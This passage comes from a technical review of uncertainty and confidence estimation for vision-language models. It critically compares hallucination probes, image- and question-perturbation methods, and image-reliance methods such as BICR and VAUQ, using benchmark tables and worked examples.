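P(I Know) also had an advantage in training, because the team tuned its settings but used the published ones for SAPLMA and InternalInspector. Another of the team's experiments gives an idea of how much this could matter. BICR extends P(I Know) with two more terms in the training loss. With both removed, it reads the same hidden state, uses the same kind of network and minimizes the same loss as P(I Know), yet their average AUROCs are 0.752 and 0.766, and on LLaVA-NeXT-13B they differ by 0.05. These differences must come from the chosen settings or from randomness in training.

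P(I Know) leads InternalInspector by only 0.017 in the pooled results, which tuning could explain. Tuning is less likely to explain the 0.036 lead over SAPLMA, although the original settings may suit SAPLMA particularly badly. A fair ranking would require tuning all three probes with the same search.

### A probe trained on text

VLCB includes no probe trained on text alone. However, the weak results outside GQA show that a probe can fail on a different type of question even when its training data includes images, which is a reason to doubt that a text-only probe would work on images without retraining.

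But a text-trained probe wouldn't necessarily do worse. A probe trained on text-only exam questions might do better on MMMU-Pro than one trained on GQA, because it would at least have seen long questions with several options. The simplest test would be to train two probes on a single vision-language model, one on its answers to text-only questions and the other on its answers to image questions, then test both on the same new image questions. Using one model would keep the changes that visual training makes to the backbone's weights from affecting the comparison. Matching the subjects and answer formats of the two training sets would show whether the lack of images itself makes a difference.

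### Degraded images and newer probes

Probes may also become less reliable when image quality is poor. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that performance fell sharply as they degraded the visual input. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that such probes respond to the quality of the visual signal, not to whether the model used it.

The drop alone doesn't establish this, because it could have other causes. Degraded images could produce hidden states unlike any in the probe's training data, which would hurt the probe whatever it had learned to detect. The model's errors could also become more random and harder for any method to predict. Training a probe on both clear and degraded images would help separate these explanations, since it would remove the mismatch with the training data but not the randomness in the errors.

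Newer probes are designed to be more selective about what they learn. *VIB-Probe* (2026) compresses its input to 256 numbers, which a linear classifier uses to predict hallucinations. During training, a penalty keeps the distribution of these numbers close to a standard Gaussian. Retaining a detail increases the penalty, so training favors keeping only details that help predict hallucinations. The paper tests the probe on four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using both yes-or-no questions and longer descriptions.

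In principle, this compression could stop a probe from learning peculiarities of its training set, which may be what goes wrong outside GQA. Training such a probe on GQA alone and testing it on VLCB's other datasets would check this directly. DHCP, one of the methods *VIB-Probe* compares against, instead learns from the attention between text and image tokens. A text-only model has no such attention, so DHCP has no direct text counterpart.

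### Conflict and ignorance

A method can also use internal features without training a probe. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for uncertainty. The model may have strong evidence both for and against an output (conflict), or little evidence either way (ignorance).

Their method takes the features that enter the model's output head, the last step before the logits. It treats each feature as evidence for or against an output and combines the evidence with Dempster's rule, from a theory that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. This takes a single pass through the model.

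A simplified case with two possibilities shows how the rule works. Suppose the supporting evidence commits a share *s* of belief to "yes" and the opposing evidence commits a share *t* to "no", and each leaves the rest uncommitted. Then

$$\text{conflict}=st,\qquad \text{ignorance}=\frac{(1-s)(1-t)}{1-st}$$

If both shares are 0.9, conflict is 0.81 and ignorance is about 0.05. If both are 0.1, conflict is 0.01 and ignorance is about 0.82. "Yes" and "no" have equal support in both cases, so a probability divided between only those two answers would be 50–50 each time. Token entropy would also be the same, even though the uncertainty comes mainly from conflict in the first case and from ignorance in the second.

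Huang and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and MoF-Models-7B. The tests covered hallucinations, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), adversarial inputs, and inputs unlike the training data. Hallucinations coincided with high conflict, and failures on unfamiliar inputs coincided with high ignorance. If that pattern holds more widely, the scores could help a system decide how to respond, which a single confidence score can't do.

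The team reports consistent gains over strong baselines, with relative improvements in AUROC of up to 10.5%. A 10.5% gain would raise an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.77. The task is broader than confidence estimation, because it includes harmful replies to jailbreaks, which aren't wrong answers in the sense that VLCB measures. Neither VLCB nor Seifi and colleagues' comparison includes the method, so its AUROC can't be compared with those of P(I Know) or P(True). It would be a useful addition to either test because it needs no labelled answers, and so can't overfit to a training set like GQA.

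## Does rewording the question or altering the image give a better signal?

Rewording the question adds little to a confidence score. Altering the image helped in one 2026 study and made almost no difference in another, but the two studies altered the image in different ways.

### What a stable answer shows

Some estimators make several versions of the input that keep its meaning, for example by rewording the question or slightly blurring the image. They collect an answer to each version and treat disagreement as uncertainty. This assumes that a model will repeat an answer when it is confident. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) compares this to a nearsighted person taking off their glasses. If they still see the same object, they were probably sure of it.

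Checking whether the answer changes can fail in two ways. A wrong answer may stay the same, as when a model calls a green banana yellow however blurred the image is. Altering the image can also remove the evidence needed to answer. If the question is about a price on a small label, blurring may make the digits unreadable and the answers inconsistent, even though the model read the original correctly. An alteration is therefore useful only if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones, which researchers have to test.

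The model's answers matter more here than its internal representations. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Wani and colleagues, which found that harmless changes to an image can substantially shift a model's internal representations even when its answer is correct.

### Averaging over eleven phrasings

Prompt Ensembles is the method in VLCB that rewords the question. For each question, gpt-5-mini writes ten alternatives, with instructions to keep yes-or-no questions in that form and to leave multiple-choice options unchanged and in the same order. The vision-language model then answers the original question and the ten alternatives separately. Each answer's likelihood is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the same score that Erol used, and the confidence is the average of the eleven likelihoods.

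Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe this as a soft consistency check, but averaging the likelihoods doesn't measure whether the answers agree. If a model answers "red" to six phrasings and "blue" to five, each time with a likelihood of 0.95, its confidence is 0.95. If it answers "red" to all eleven with a likelihood of 0.80, its confidence is 0.80, so the method ranks the contradictory answers above the unanimous ones.

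The results vary widely between models:

| Model | AUROC of Prompt Ensembles | Average answer length, in words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.735 | 11.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.685 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.618 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.529 | 2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.434 | 26.1 |
| Average | 0.600 | |

On InternVL3.5-14B, the method does worse than chance. Long answers cause token entropy to fail and could contribute here too, but they can't be the whole explanation because the model with the second-worst result gives the shortest answers. The scores also pool all the datasets, and a model may write longer or less predictable answers on some datasets than on others.

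VLCB doesn't report the likelihood of the answer to the original question alone, so readers can't tell whether the ten rewordings improved the score. The average of 0.600 is evidence against using likelihood as a confidence score on these models, but it doesn't show whether consistent answers are more reliable.

### Agreement between reworded questions

In *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), Khan and Fu tested a method that rewords the question and measures how well the new answers agree with the original one. It needs only the model's text output, so it also works on commercial models that don't expose their probabilities.

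Huy and colleagues included Khan and Fu's method in their 2026 comparison. Their main dataset was A-OKVQA, with 1,145 questions about photographs that also require general knowledge. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.70 across five models, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy, which doesn't reword anything. SelfCheckGPT, a text method from 2023, is a closer comparison because it also checks samples against the original answer but doesn't reword the question. The better of its two versions also averaged 0.70, so rewording seems to have added almost nothing. On MM-Vet, Khan and Fu's method scored 0.13 below SelfCheckGPT on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.02 above it on Gemma 3.

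Huy and colleagues argue that rewording is a poor way to find visual uncertainty because it changes the input too much. They encoded image-question pairs with a separate embedding model, which places inputs with similar meanings close together. On average, rewording the question moved a pair nearly five times as far as adding slight noise to the image (0.056 vs. 0.012).

They also combined several rewordings with several noisy images, collected an answer to each combination, and grouped the answers by meaning. For each group *c*, they calculated the share that came from its most common rewording *l* and from its most common image version *m*:

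$$P_T(c)=\frac{\max_l n_c(l)}{n_c},\qquad P_I(c)=\frac{\max_m n_c(m)}{n_c}$$

Suppose a model answers four rewordings of a question for each of four images. Two rewordings always produce "pouch" and the other two always produce "bag", regardless of the image. Each group of matching answers then contains eight answers, four from each of its two rewordings and two from each image. Text purity is therefore 4/8 = 0.50 and image purity is 2/8 = 0.25. Text purity is higher because the wording determines the answer.

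Text purity was higher on all four models tested, by a wide margin on Qwen2.5-VL (54% compared with 39%) but only slightly on Gemma 3 (37% compared with 35%). This shows that changes in wording cause more of the disagreement than this amount of image noise does. The disagreement could still be informative, because a model that changes its answer when someone rephrases the question may well be unreliable on that question. Heavier noise would also have narrowed the gap. The AUROC results are stronger evidence against rewording, because they measure whether rewording helps find errors.

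### Blurring and rewording together

VL-Uncertainty changes both the image and the question. It makes five copies of the image with increasing blur, and a small language model writes five rewordings of the question at increasing temperatures. The method pairs them in order, from the least blurred image with the mildest rewording to the most blurred image with the strongest. The vision-language model answers each pair, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

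VLCB leaves out VL-Uncertainty. Khanmohammadi and colleagues mistakenly group it with techniques that rewrite the answer instead of scoring it. VL-Uncertainty keeps the original answer and gives it an entropy score.

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, VL-Uncertainty had higher detection accuracy than semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of ten models and four benchmarks. Detection accuracy is the share of answers that a method correctly classifies as right or wrong, and both methods classified an answer as wrong if its entropy was above 1. The average gain was 6.5 percentage points on MM-Vet, 9.7 on LLaVA-Bench, 4.3 on MMMU and 2.6 on ScienceQA.

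The fixed threshold makes the gains hard to interpret. With five answers and natural logarithms, a split of three, one and one has an entropy of 0.95, and a split of two, two and one has an entropy of 1.05, so the rule flags an answer only when no meaning gets three of the five votes. Any alteration that scatters the answers makes the rule flag more questions, and if the model is usually wrong, flagging more questions raises the accuracy even when they are picked at random. For example, if a model gets 70 of 100 questions wrong, flagging 40 at random gives an expected accuracy of 46%, while flagging 80 at random gives 62% without being any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

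Zhang and colleagues tested the two alterations separately on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the 218 questions of MM-Vet:

| Alteration | Detection accuracy | Extra questions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | |
| Rewording only | 74.3% | 4 |
| Blurring only | 77.1% | 10 |
| Both | 82.1% | 21 |

The 82.1% is probably optimistic because the team compared several blur strengths, rewording temperatures and rewording models on these same questions, and the final method uses the settings that did best in each comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter rewording model instead of the 3-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell to 73.4%, only two questions better than with no alteration.

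The same experiments give some evidence that altering an image can remove information needed to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve kinds of image change, apparently all combined with rewording. Erasing a square from the image gave the lowest accuracy (64.7%), followed by cropping (67.4%). But changing the contrast, which removes nothing, also gave slightly lower accuracy than no alteration (71.6%). Blurring was the only change to give higher accuracy than rewording alone.

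### The retest by Seifi and colleagues

Seifi and colleagues retested VL-Uncertainty on twelve models with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They also tested VASE, which compares a model's answers for a clean image with its answers for a noisy one.

| Method | Passes through the model | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
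| VL-Uncertainty, ten samples | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| VASE, five samples | 6 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With ten samples, VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy have the same average. Their detection accuracy is also the same, 67.0%, when each method has its own threshold from a calibration sample. The new results cover all four of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks and five of their models, so the original gain probably came largely from the fixed threshold.

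Huy and colleagues' results on A-OKVQA agree. VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy both average 0.715 over the five models, though VL-Uncertainty does better on two models and worse on the other three. On MM-Vet, VL-Uncertainty does worse than semantic entropy on both models tested.

Seifi and colleagues also applied each alteration separately, on a subset of their data:

| Alteration | AUROC | Coverage at a 20% risk budget |
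|---|---|---|
| None (semantic entropy) | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Rewording | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Blurring | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Both (VL-Uncertainty) | 0.67 | 0.14 |

None of the alterations improved on ordinary sampling overall. VL-Uncertainty had a small advantage on long answers from the largest models (26B to 72B parameters), with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.70 for semantic entropy. But P(True) did better still on these answers and needed only two passes.

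### Comparing clean and distorted images

Liao and colleagues introduced vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) in 2025 for questions about medical images. As *UniVRSE* (2025) describes it, the method estimates how the model's answers are distributed over meanings, first for the original image and then for a distorted copy. It then contrasts the two distributions and uses the entropy of the resulting distribution as the uncertainty score.

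VL-Uncertainty combines the answers from all its altered inputs, so it can't show whether a meaning became more or less common as the image got worse. VASE keeps the answers for the clean image separate from those for the noisy one. If "fracture" is common with the clean X-ray and rare with the noisy one, the image probably supported that answer. If it is equally common with both, the model may have taken it from the wording of the question. This contrast is meant to give more weight to what the image contributes.

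In the retest, VASE beat semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.04 for every answer length when both used five samples. Seifi and colleagues conclude that perturbation doesn't consistently improve on ordinary sampling. That conclusion fits the VL-Uncertainty results but not these VASE results, which are the study's best evidence that altering the image can help.

How much VASE helps depends on how samples were counted in the retest. Six passes would allow one for the answer and five for samples, which would have to be split between the two images. If VASE drew five samples for each image, it would need eleven passes and would only tie with semantic entropy given the same number. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) puts both methods at more than 20 generations per question, so other researchers run VASE with many more samples than the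 retest used.

### Adding noise to the image alone

Huy and colleagues designed Visual Semantic Entropy to catch the confident misreadings that ordinary sampling misses. The method leaves the question unchanged and makes ten copies of the image, each with slight random noise in every pixel. The noise has a standard deviation of 20, about 8% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The model then answers once per copy at temperature 1.

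The program groups the answers by meaning and chooses a typical answer, or prototype, for each group. If *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, and *d* is the distance in meaning between two prototypes *p<sub>k</sub>* and *p<sub>k′</sub>*, the uncertainty is

$$u=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

Suppose six of ten answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket", and each pair of meanings is 0.5 apart. Then *u* is 0.27. If the meanings were instead "pouch", "bicycle" and "cloud", each 0.9 apart, *u* would be 0.49. Semantic entropy based on shares would be 0.90 nats in both cases because it does not take distance into account.

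The tests covered five datasets and five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, although only A-OKVQA had results for all five models. On A-OKVQA, Visual Semantic Entropy averaged 0.775, compared with 0.715 for semantic entropy, and scored highest on every model.

The noise and the prototypes could both have contributed to this gain, so Huy and colleagues added noise to each of three scoring methods. The third, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), comes from text research and averages the distances between sampled answers without grouping them first.

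| Model | Semantic entropy, without → with noise | Prototypes, without → with noise | SNNE, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 → 0.761 | 0.711 → 0.783 | 0.700 → 0.720 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732 → 0.775 | 0.745 → 0.778 | 0.651 → 0.746 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 → 0.788 | 0.762 → 0.798 | 0.747 → 0.757 |

The paper highlights a gain of up to 9.5 percentage points, for SNNE on Gemma 3, but this figure is probably wrong. In the paper's main results on the same dataset, SNNE scores 0.744 on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.700 on Gemma 3 and 0.651 on LLaVA-NeXT. The table of noise effects seems to shift these scores by one model, listing Gemma 3's score for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT's score for Gemma 3. With the scores from the main results, noise improves SNNE by 4.6 percentage points on Gemma 3 and lowers it by 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-VL.

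The semantic entropy scores match the main results within rounding. Adding noise to the images raised these scores by 0.041 to 0.059 on three models, with the same question and number of samples. Replacing semantic entropy with prototypes on the noisy images added only another 0.003 to 0.022, so most of the improvement comes from altering the image.

### Does the noise find visual uncertainty?

If noise helps by exposing a doubtful reading of the image, it should help most when added to the objects the question is about. Huy and colleagues used an image segmentation model to find the objects named in the questions and answers, then added noise only inside or only outside those regions. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside, 0.752 with noise outside and 0.783 with noise everywhere.

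They take this as evidence that the score reflects visual ambiguity rather than general instability caused by the noise. But if the test used Qwen2.5-VL, whose full-image result is identical, the result without noise was 0.711. Noise outside the relevant objects would then give a gain of 0.041, compared with 0.072 for noise everywhere. Some of that gain could come from useful background, or from relevant objects that the segmentation model missed. It could also mean that wrong answers are easier to disturb, whatever part of the image changes.

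Results on misleading images are mixed. VILP contains pictures that contradict what the question's wording suggests, and *VLMs are Biased* contains pictures designed to trigger memorized answers. The table compares semantic entropy with the full method, including its prototypes.

| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
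| VILP | Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs are Biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs are Biased | Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

The method does best where ordinary sampling fails most clearly, on VILP with Qwen2.5-VL, but it hardly changes Gemma 3's result on the same images. Huy and colleagues also found that adding noise raised the entropy of confident misreadings by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 nats across two datasets and two models, and the increase wasn't statistically significant in one of the four cases. If one of ten identical answers changes, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 nats, so many stable wrong answers must remain stable when the image is noisy.

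### Why the studies disagree

Seifi and colleagues found no benefit from blurring, while Huy and colleagues found a clear benefit from noise. These are the main differences between the experiments that altered only the image:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Seifi and colleagues | Huy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image change | Blur, radius 0.6 to 1.4 | Blur, radius 0.6 to 1.4 | Noise, standard deviation 20 |
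| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average over several models | Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL |
| Questions | MM-Vet | Subset of the test data | A-OKVQA |
| Measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC | AUROC |
| Effect on semantic entropy | +4.6 points | 0.00 | +0.04 to +0.06 |

Huy and colleagues also tried blurring, and with prototypes it raised the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.749 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.745 to 0.782 on Gemma 3, so the choice of blur over noise doesn't seem to explain the difference. Huy and colleagues used a blur radius of 1% of the image size, or about 6 pixels for a photograph 640 pixels wide. If Seifi and colleagues' radii are in pixels, their blur was several times weaker. It may have changed the visual tokens so little that their method was almost the same as ordinary sampling, which would explain why the AUROC didn't move.

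Too much alteration should also hurt, since it eventually destroys the evidence. Huy and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to 500, and 20 worked best, although stronger noise lowered the AUROC only slightly. They didn't test weaker noise, so the best level could be below 20. Rotating, shifting and stretching the image gave an AUROC of 0.742 on Gemma 3, slightly worse than leaving the image unaltered. Covering random patches worked best (0.793 on Qwen2.5-VL), even though erasing part of the image did worst in Zhang and colleagues' test. However, the patch result is the best of several strengths tried on the same data, so it has an advantage over noise tested at a single strength.

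The type of question may matter too. A-OKVQA uses everyday photographs, and a little noise usually leaves the relevant object recognizable. ScienceQA and MMMU, which make up a large part of Seifi and colleagues' benchmarks, include maps, graphs and scientific diagrams. A wrong answer on these may come from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, so the model can repeat it however the image changes. Huy and colleagues give a similar explanation for why ordinary sampling does well on MM-Vet, which they describe as mainly a test of reasoning.

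A direct test would apply the same noise to the models and questions from both studies and compare each score with semantic entropy on the same answers. It should include noise levels below 20 and report results for diagrams and photographs separately. For now, the case for altering the image is strongest for short questions about everyday photographs, when the question is left unchanged and the noise is slight. The case for VL-Uncertainty's combination of blurring and rewording is weak.

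Adding noise to the image requires no more answers than semantic entropy, because each answer is sampled from a different noisy copy. It takes more computation per sample, since the model has to process every copy separately, while ordinary samples can share the work of reading one image and question. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses altered inputs during training, to make the model's stated confidence about objects more accurate. Neither VLCB nor Seifi and colleagues' comparison tests this method, so there are no shared results showing whether it works better than altering the image when the model answers.

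## Do methods that check whether the image was used work better?

In their designers' own tests, methods that check whether the image made a difference beat the text methods they build on. AUROC rises by 0.02 to 0.03 for two of the four methods below and by more for the other two. It is less clear that these methods work by detecting answers that don't depend on the image. In one test, answers that stayed the same when a random picture replaced the real one were correct more often than answers that changed.

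These methods all compare the model's behavior with and without the visual evidence. If a model is as confident that a banana is yellow without the photograph as with it, the photograph contributed nothing, and the method should assign the answer lower confidence.

Four methods from 2026 apply this idea in different ways. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use it to train BICR, the probe they introduced with VLCB. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) hides the most important parts of the image after the model has answered. VIG-TUQ, introduced in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026), weights each token's entropy by how much the image affects that token. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains the model itself to state how sure it is of what it sees.

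| Method | What it hides | When it makes the comparison | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | The whole image | While training the probe | For training |
| VAUQ | The regions with the most attention | For every answer | Not for training |
| VIG-TUQ | The whole image | For every answer | For tuning |
| VL-Calibration | 80% of the image, at random | While training the model | For training |

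### Training a probe with black images

BICR stands for Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking. Like P(I Know), it is a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For each training question, Khanmohammadi and colleagues run the vision-language model twice, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size, and save both hidden states. A single probe, with one set of weights, scores them both. Its training loss has three parts:

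$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bce}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Brier}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}$$

The first part is the weighted cross-entropy that P(I Know) also uses, and the second is the Brier score. Both use only the real-image confidences. The third part compares the confidence for the real image with the confidence for the black one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}=\frac{\sum_i y_i\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-(\hat c_i^{\,\mathrm{real}}-\hat c_i^{\,\mathrm{black}})\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

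Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if not, and *γ* is the margin by which confidence with the real image should exceed confidence with the black one. Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the probe gives a correct answer a confidence of 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one. The gap of 0.05 is 0.05 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.05. If the black-image confidence were 0.70 or lower, the penalty would be 0. Wrong answers don't count in this term, because the team sees no reason to expect confidence in them to be higher with one image than with the other.

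At test time, the probe uses one hidden state from a single pass with the real image, so it takes no more compute than P(I Know) but doesn't test whether the current answer would change without the image. It can only give low confidence to hidden states that resemble those it was trained to score low.

These are the pooled results on VLCB:

| Model | AUROC, P(I Know) | AUROC, BICR without the ranking term | AUROC, BICR | ECE, P(I Know) → BICR |
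|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.811 | 0.085 → 0.060 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.075 → 0.089 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.789 | 0.108 → 0.057 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.108 → 0.079 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.761 | 0.753 | 0.766 | 0.089 → 0.070 |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.753 | 0.786 | 0.093 → 0.071 |

BICR has the best average AUROC and ECE (7.1%) of the eight methods in the benchmark. Removing the ranking term lowers AUROC by 3.3 points, but this drop overstates what the black images add, because the reduced version does worse than P(I Know) despite having almost the same loss. BICR's 2.1-point gain over P(I Know) is a safer estimate.

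The ranking term mainly lowers confidence in wrong answers, from an average of 0.49 to 0.42. Average confidence in correct answers falls only from 0.72 to 0.70. This makes high scores more reliable. Of the answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8, 72% are correct with the term and 64% without it.

When every dataset counts equally, BICR's AUROC is no longer significantly different from P(I Know)'s, although its calibration is still significantly better. The gain in ranking therefore depends on GQA and POPE, the two largest datasets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that BICR helps most on medical and college questions, where the image is most necessary. This seems true only of calibration, since they also call the ranking results on those datasets contested.

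### Black, white and blurred images

If BICR works by teaching the probe what a missing image looks like, a white image should do nearly as well as a black one. The team tested five kinds of blank image on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Image used in the ranking term | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.801 |
| Original with its pixels shuffled | 0.722 |
| Random pixels | 0.704 |
| Heavily blurred original | 0.701 |
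| White | 0.678 |
| None (no ranking term) | 0.772 |

All four alternatives do worse than using no ranking term. Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that the other images still give the model something to represent, and that only black comes close to "no image". This is plausible for a blurred photograph, but less so for a white rectangle, which contains no more information than a black one.

A fault in the evaluation might also explain the gap. The team reports a second measure of ranking, the area under the precision-recall curve. For random scores, this area equals the share of answers in the class being detected, which is about 0.69 for correct answers on this model. The black image gets 0.90, but the four alternatives get only 0.51 to 0.54, which is worse than random, even though their AUROCs are well above chance. These figures make sense if the program treated correct answers as the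 class to detect for black and wrong answers for the alternatives. The team reused its existing black-image probes but extracted new hidden states and trained new probes for the alternatives, so the two groups may differ in other ways too. Repeating the black-image test with the new procedure would show whether color matters this much.

### Answers that survive a change of image

To test whether BICR detects answers that ignore the image, the team swapped each test image for a random one and checked whether the model's first token changed. The token stayed the same for 30% of questions on Gemma-3-27B and up to 63% on DeepSeek-VL2. On these unchanged answers, BICR had a significantly lower Brier score than the other methods in 31 of 35 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on Gemma.

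Compared with P(I Know), BICR lowers the Brier score by an average of about 0.010 on both the unchanged answers and the full test set. These figures don't support Khanmohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that BICR's calibration advantage is concentrated on the unchanged answers. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the team averaged each answer's confidence over five training runs before scoring the unchanged answers.

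The claim is better supported in the most dangerous cases, where the first token stayed the same, the model gave it a probability above 0.8, and the answer was wrong. On all five models, BICR gives these answers lower confidence than any other trained method does. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its average is 0.49, compared with 0.67 for P(I Know). Part of this difference arises because BICR is less confident in general, averaging 0.69 across all unchanged answers compared with 0.81 for P(I Know). But BICR's confidence also drops further below that average for the dangerous errors, by 0.20 compared with 0.13 for P(I Know).

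An unchanged first token is also weak evidence that a model ignored the image. If the question is "Is there a spoon in the image?" and the answer is "no", a random replacement image probably has no spoon either, so a model that uses both images correctly should answer "no" both times. Answers can also differ only after the first token, as in "The car is red" and "The car is blue". This may be why DeepSeek-VL2 and InternVL3.5-14B, which write the longest answers, have the largest shares of unchanged first tokens.

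The team also compared BICR with a score that does contrast two images at test time. They derived it from Visual Contrastive Decoding, a method for reducing hallucinations that contrasts the model's outputs for an image and a distorted copy. On POPE, this score had an AUROC of 0.775 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.647 with Qwen-VL-Chat, while BICR had 0.818 and 0.808. BICR had the advantage of learning from labelled answers.

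### Hiding the regions that matter

VAUQ checks each answer directly and doesn't train a probe. After the model has answered, the program adds up how much attention the answer's tokens paid to each visual token in the middle and later layers. It removes the visual tokens with the most attention, runs the model over the same answer again, and compares the mean token entropy *H* of the two passes:

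$$\mathrm{IS}=H(\text{answer}\mid\text{masked image})-H(\text{answer}\mid\text{image})$$

$$u=H(\text{answer}\mid\text{image})-\alpha\,\mathrm{IS}$$

IS is the image-information score, and *α* sets its weight. Suppose *α* is 1 and two answers both have an entropy of 0.40 with the full image. Masking raises the first answer's entropy to 0.90, so its uncertainty score is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. It raises the second's to 0.45, so its score is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Entropy alone would rank the answers equally, but VAUQ rates the first as less uncertain because it depended more on the hidden regions.

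The score can miss the image's effect on the answer because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not which answer they favor. Suppose a model correctly answers "green" for a green banana, with an entropy of 0.50. When the program hides the banana, the model relies on its language prior and becomes almost certain of "yellow", with an entropy of 0.10. IS is then −0.40 and the uncertainty score rises to 0.90, although the image changed the model's answer from "yellow" to "green". A measure that compares the two probability distributions would detect this change.

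Park and colleagues compared VAUQ with eight other methods on four models and four datasets. VAUQ had the best AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets were VILP, MM-Vet, VisualCoT (questions that require finding evidence in the image) and CVBench (multiple-choice questions about perception). The table gives averages over the four datasets for VAUQ and four of the other methods. Perplexity uses the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and SVAR uses only the model's attention to the image.

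| Model | VAUQ | VL-Uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Perplexity is the closest of these to VAUQ without its masking step, and VAUQ scores about 0.11 higher. Park and colleagues emphasize the improvement on VILP's misleading images, where VAUQ scores 0.770 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and the next best method scores 0.637. The lead is much smaller with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.641 compared with 0.613), and VL-Uncertainty does better than VAUQ with InternVL3.5-8B.

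In Park and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy does suspiciously badly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.60. Hoche and colleagues measured an average of 0.65 for the same model on other datasets, and Huy and colleagues got 0.70 for Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA. If the model's samples were nearly always identical in Park and colleagues' setup, semantic entropy would have had little variation to measure. These low scores probably exaggerate VAUQ's lead of 0.16 on this model.

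### Which tokens should count?

VIG-TUQ uses the image's influence in a different way from VAUQ. It doesn't treat an answer that depends on the image as more certain. Instead, it gives the entropy of image-dependent tokens more weight:

$$u=\sum_t\bigl(\alpha_J\,S^{J}_t+\alpha_A\,S^{A}_t\bigr)H_t$$

*H<sub>t</sub>* is the entropy at token *t*. *S<sup>J</sup>* depends on how much removing the image changes the model's probabilities for that token, measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. *S<sup>A</sup>* depends on how much attention goes to the image at that token. The program divides *S<sup>J</sup>* and *S<sup>A</sup>* by their respective totals over the answer, so the weights show only which tokens depend on the image more than others.

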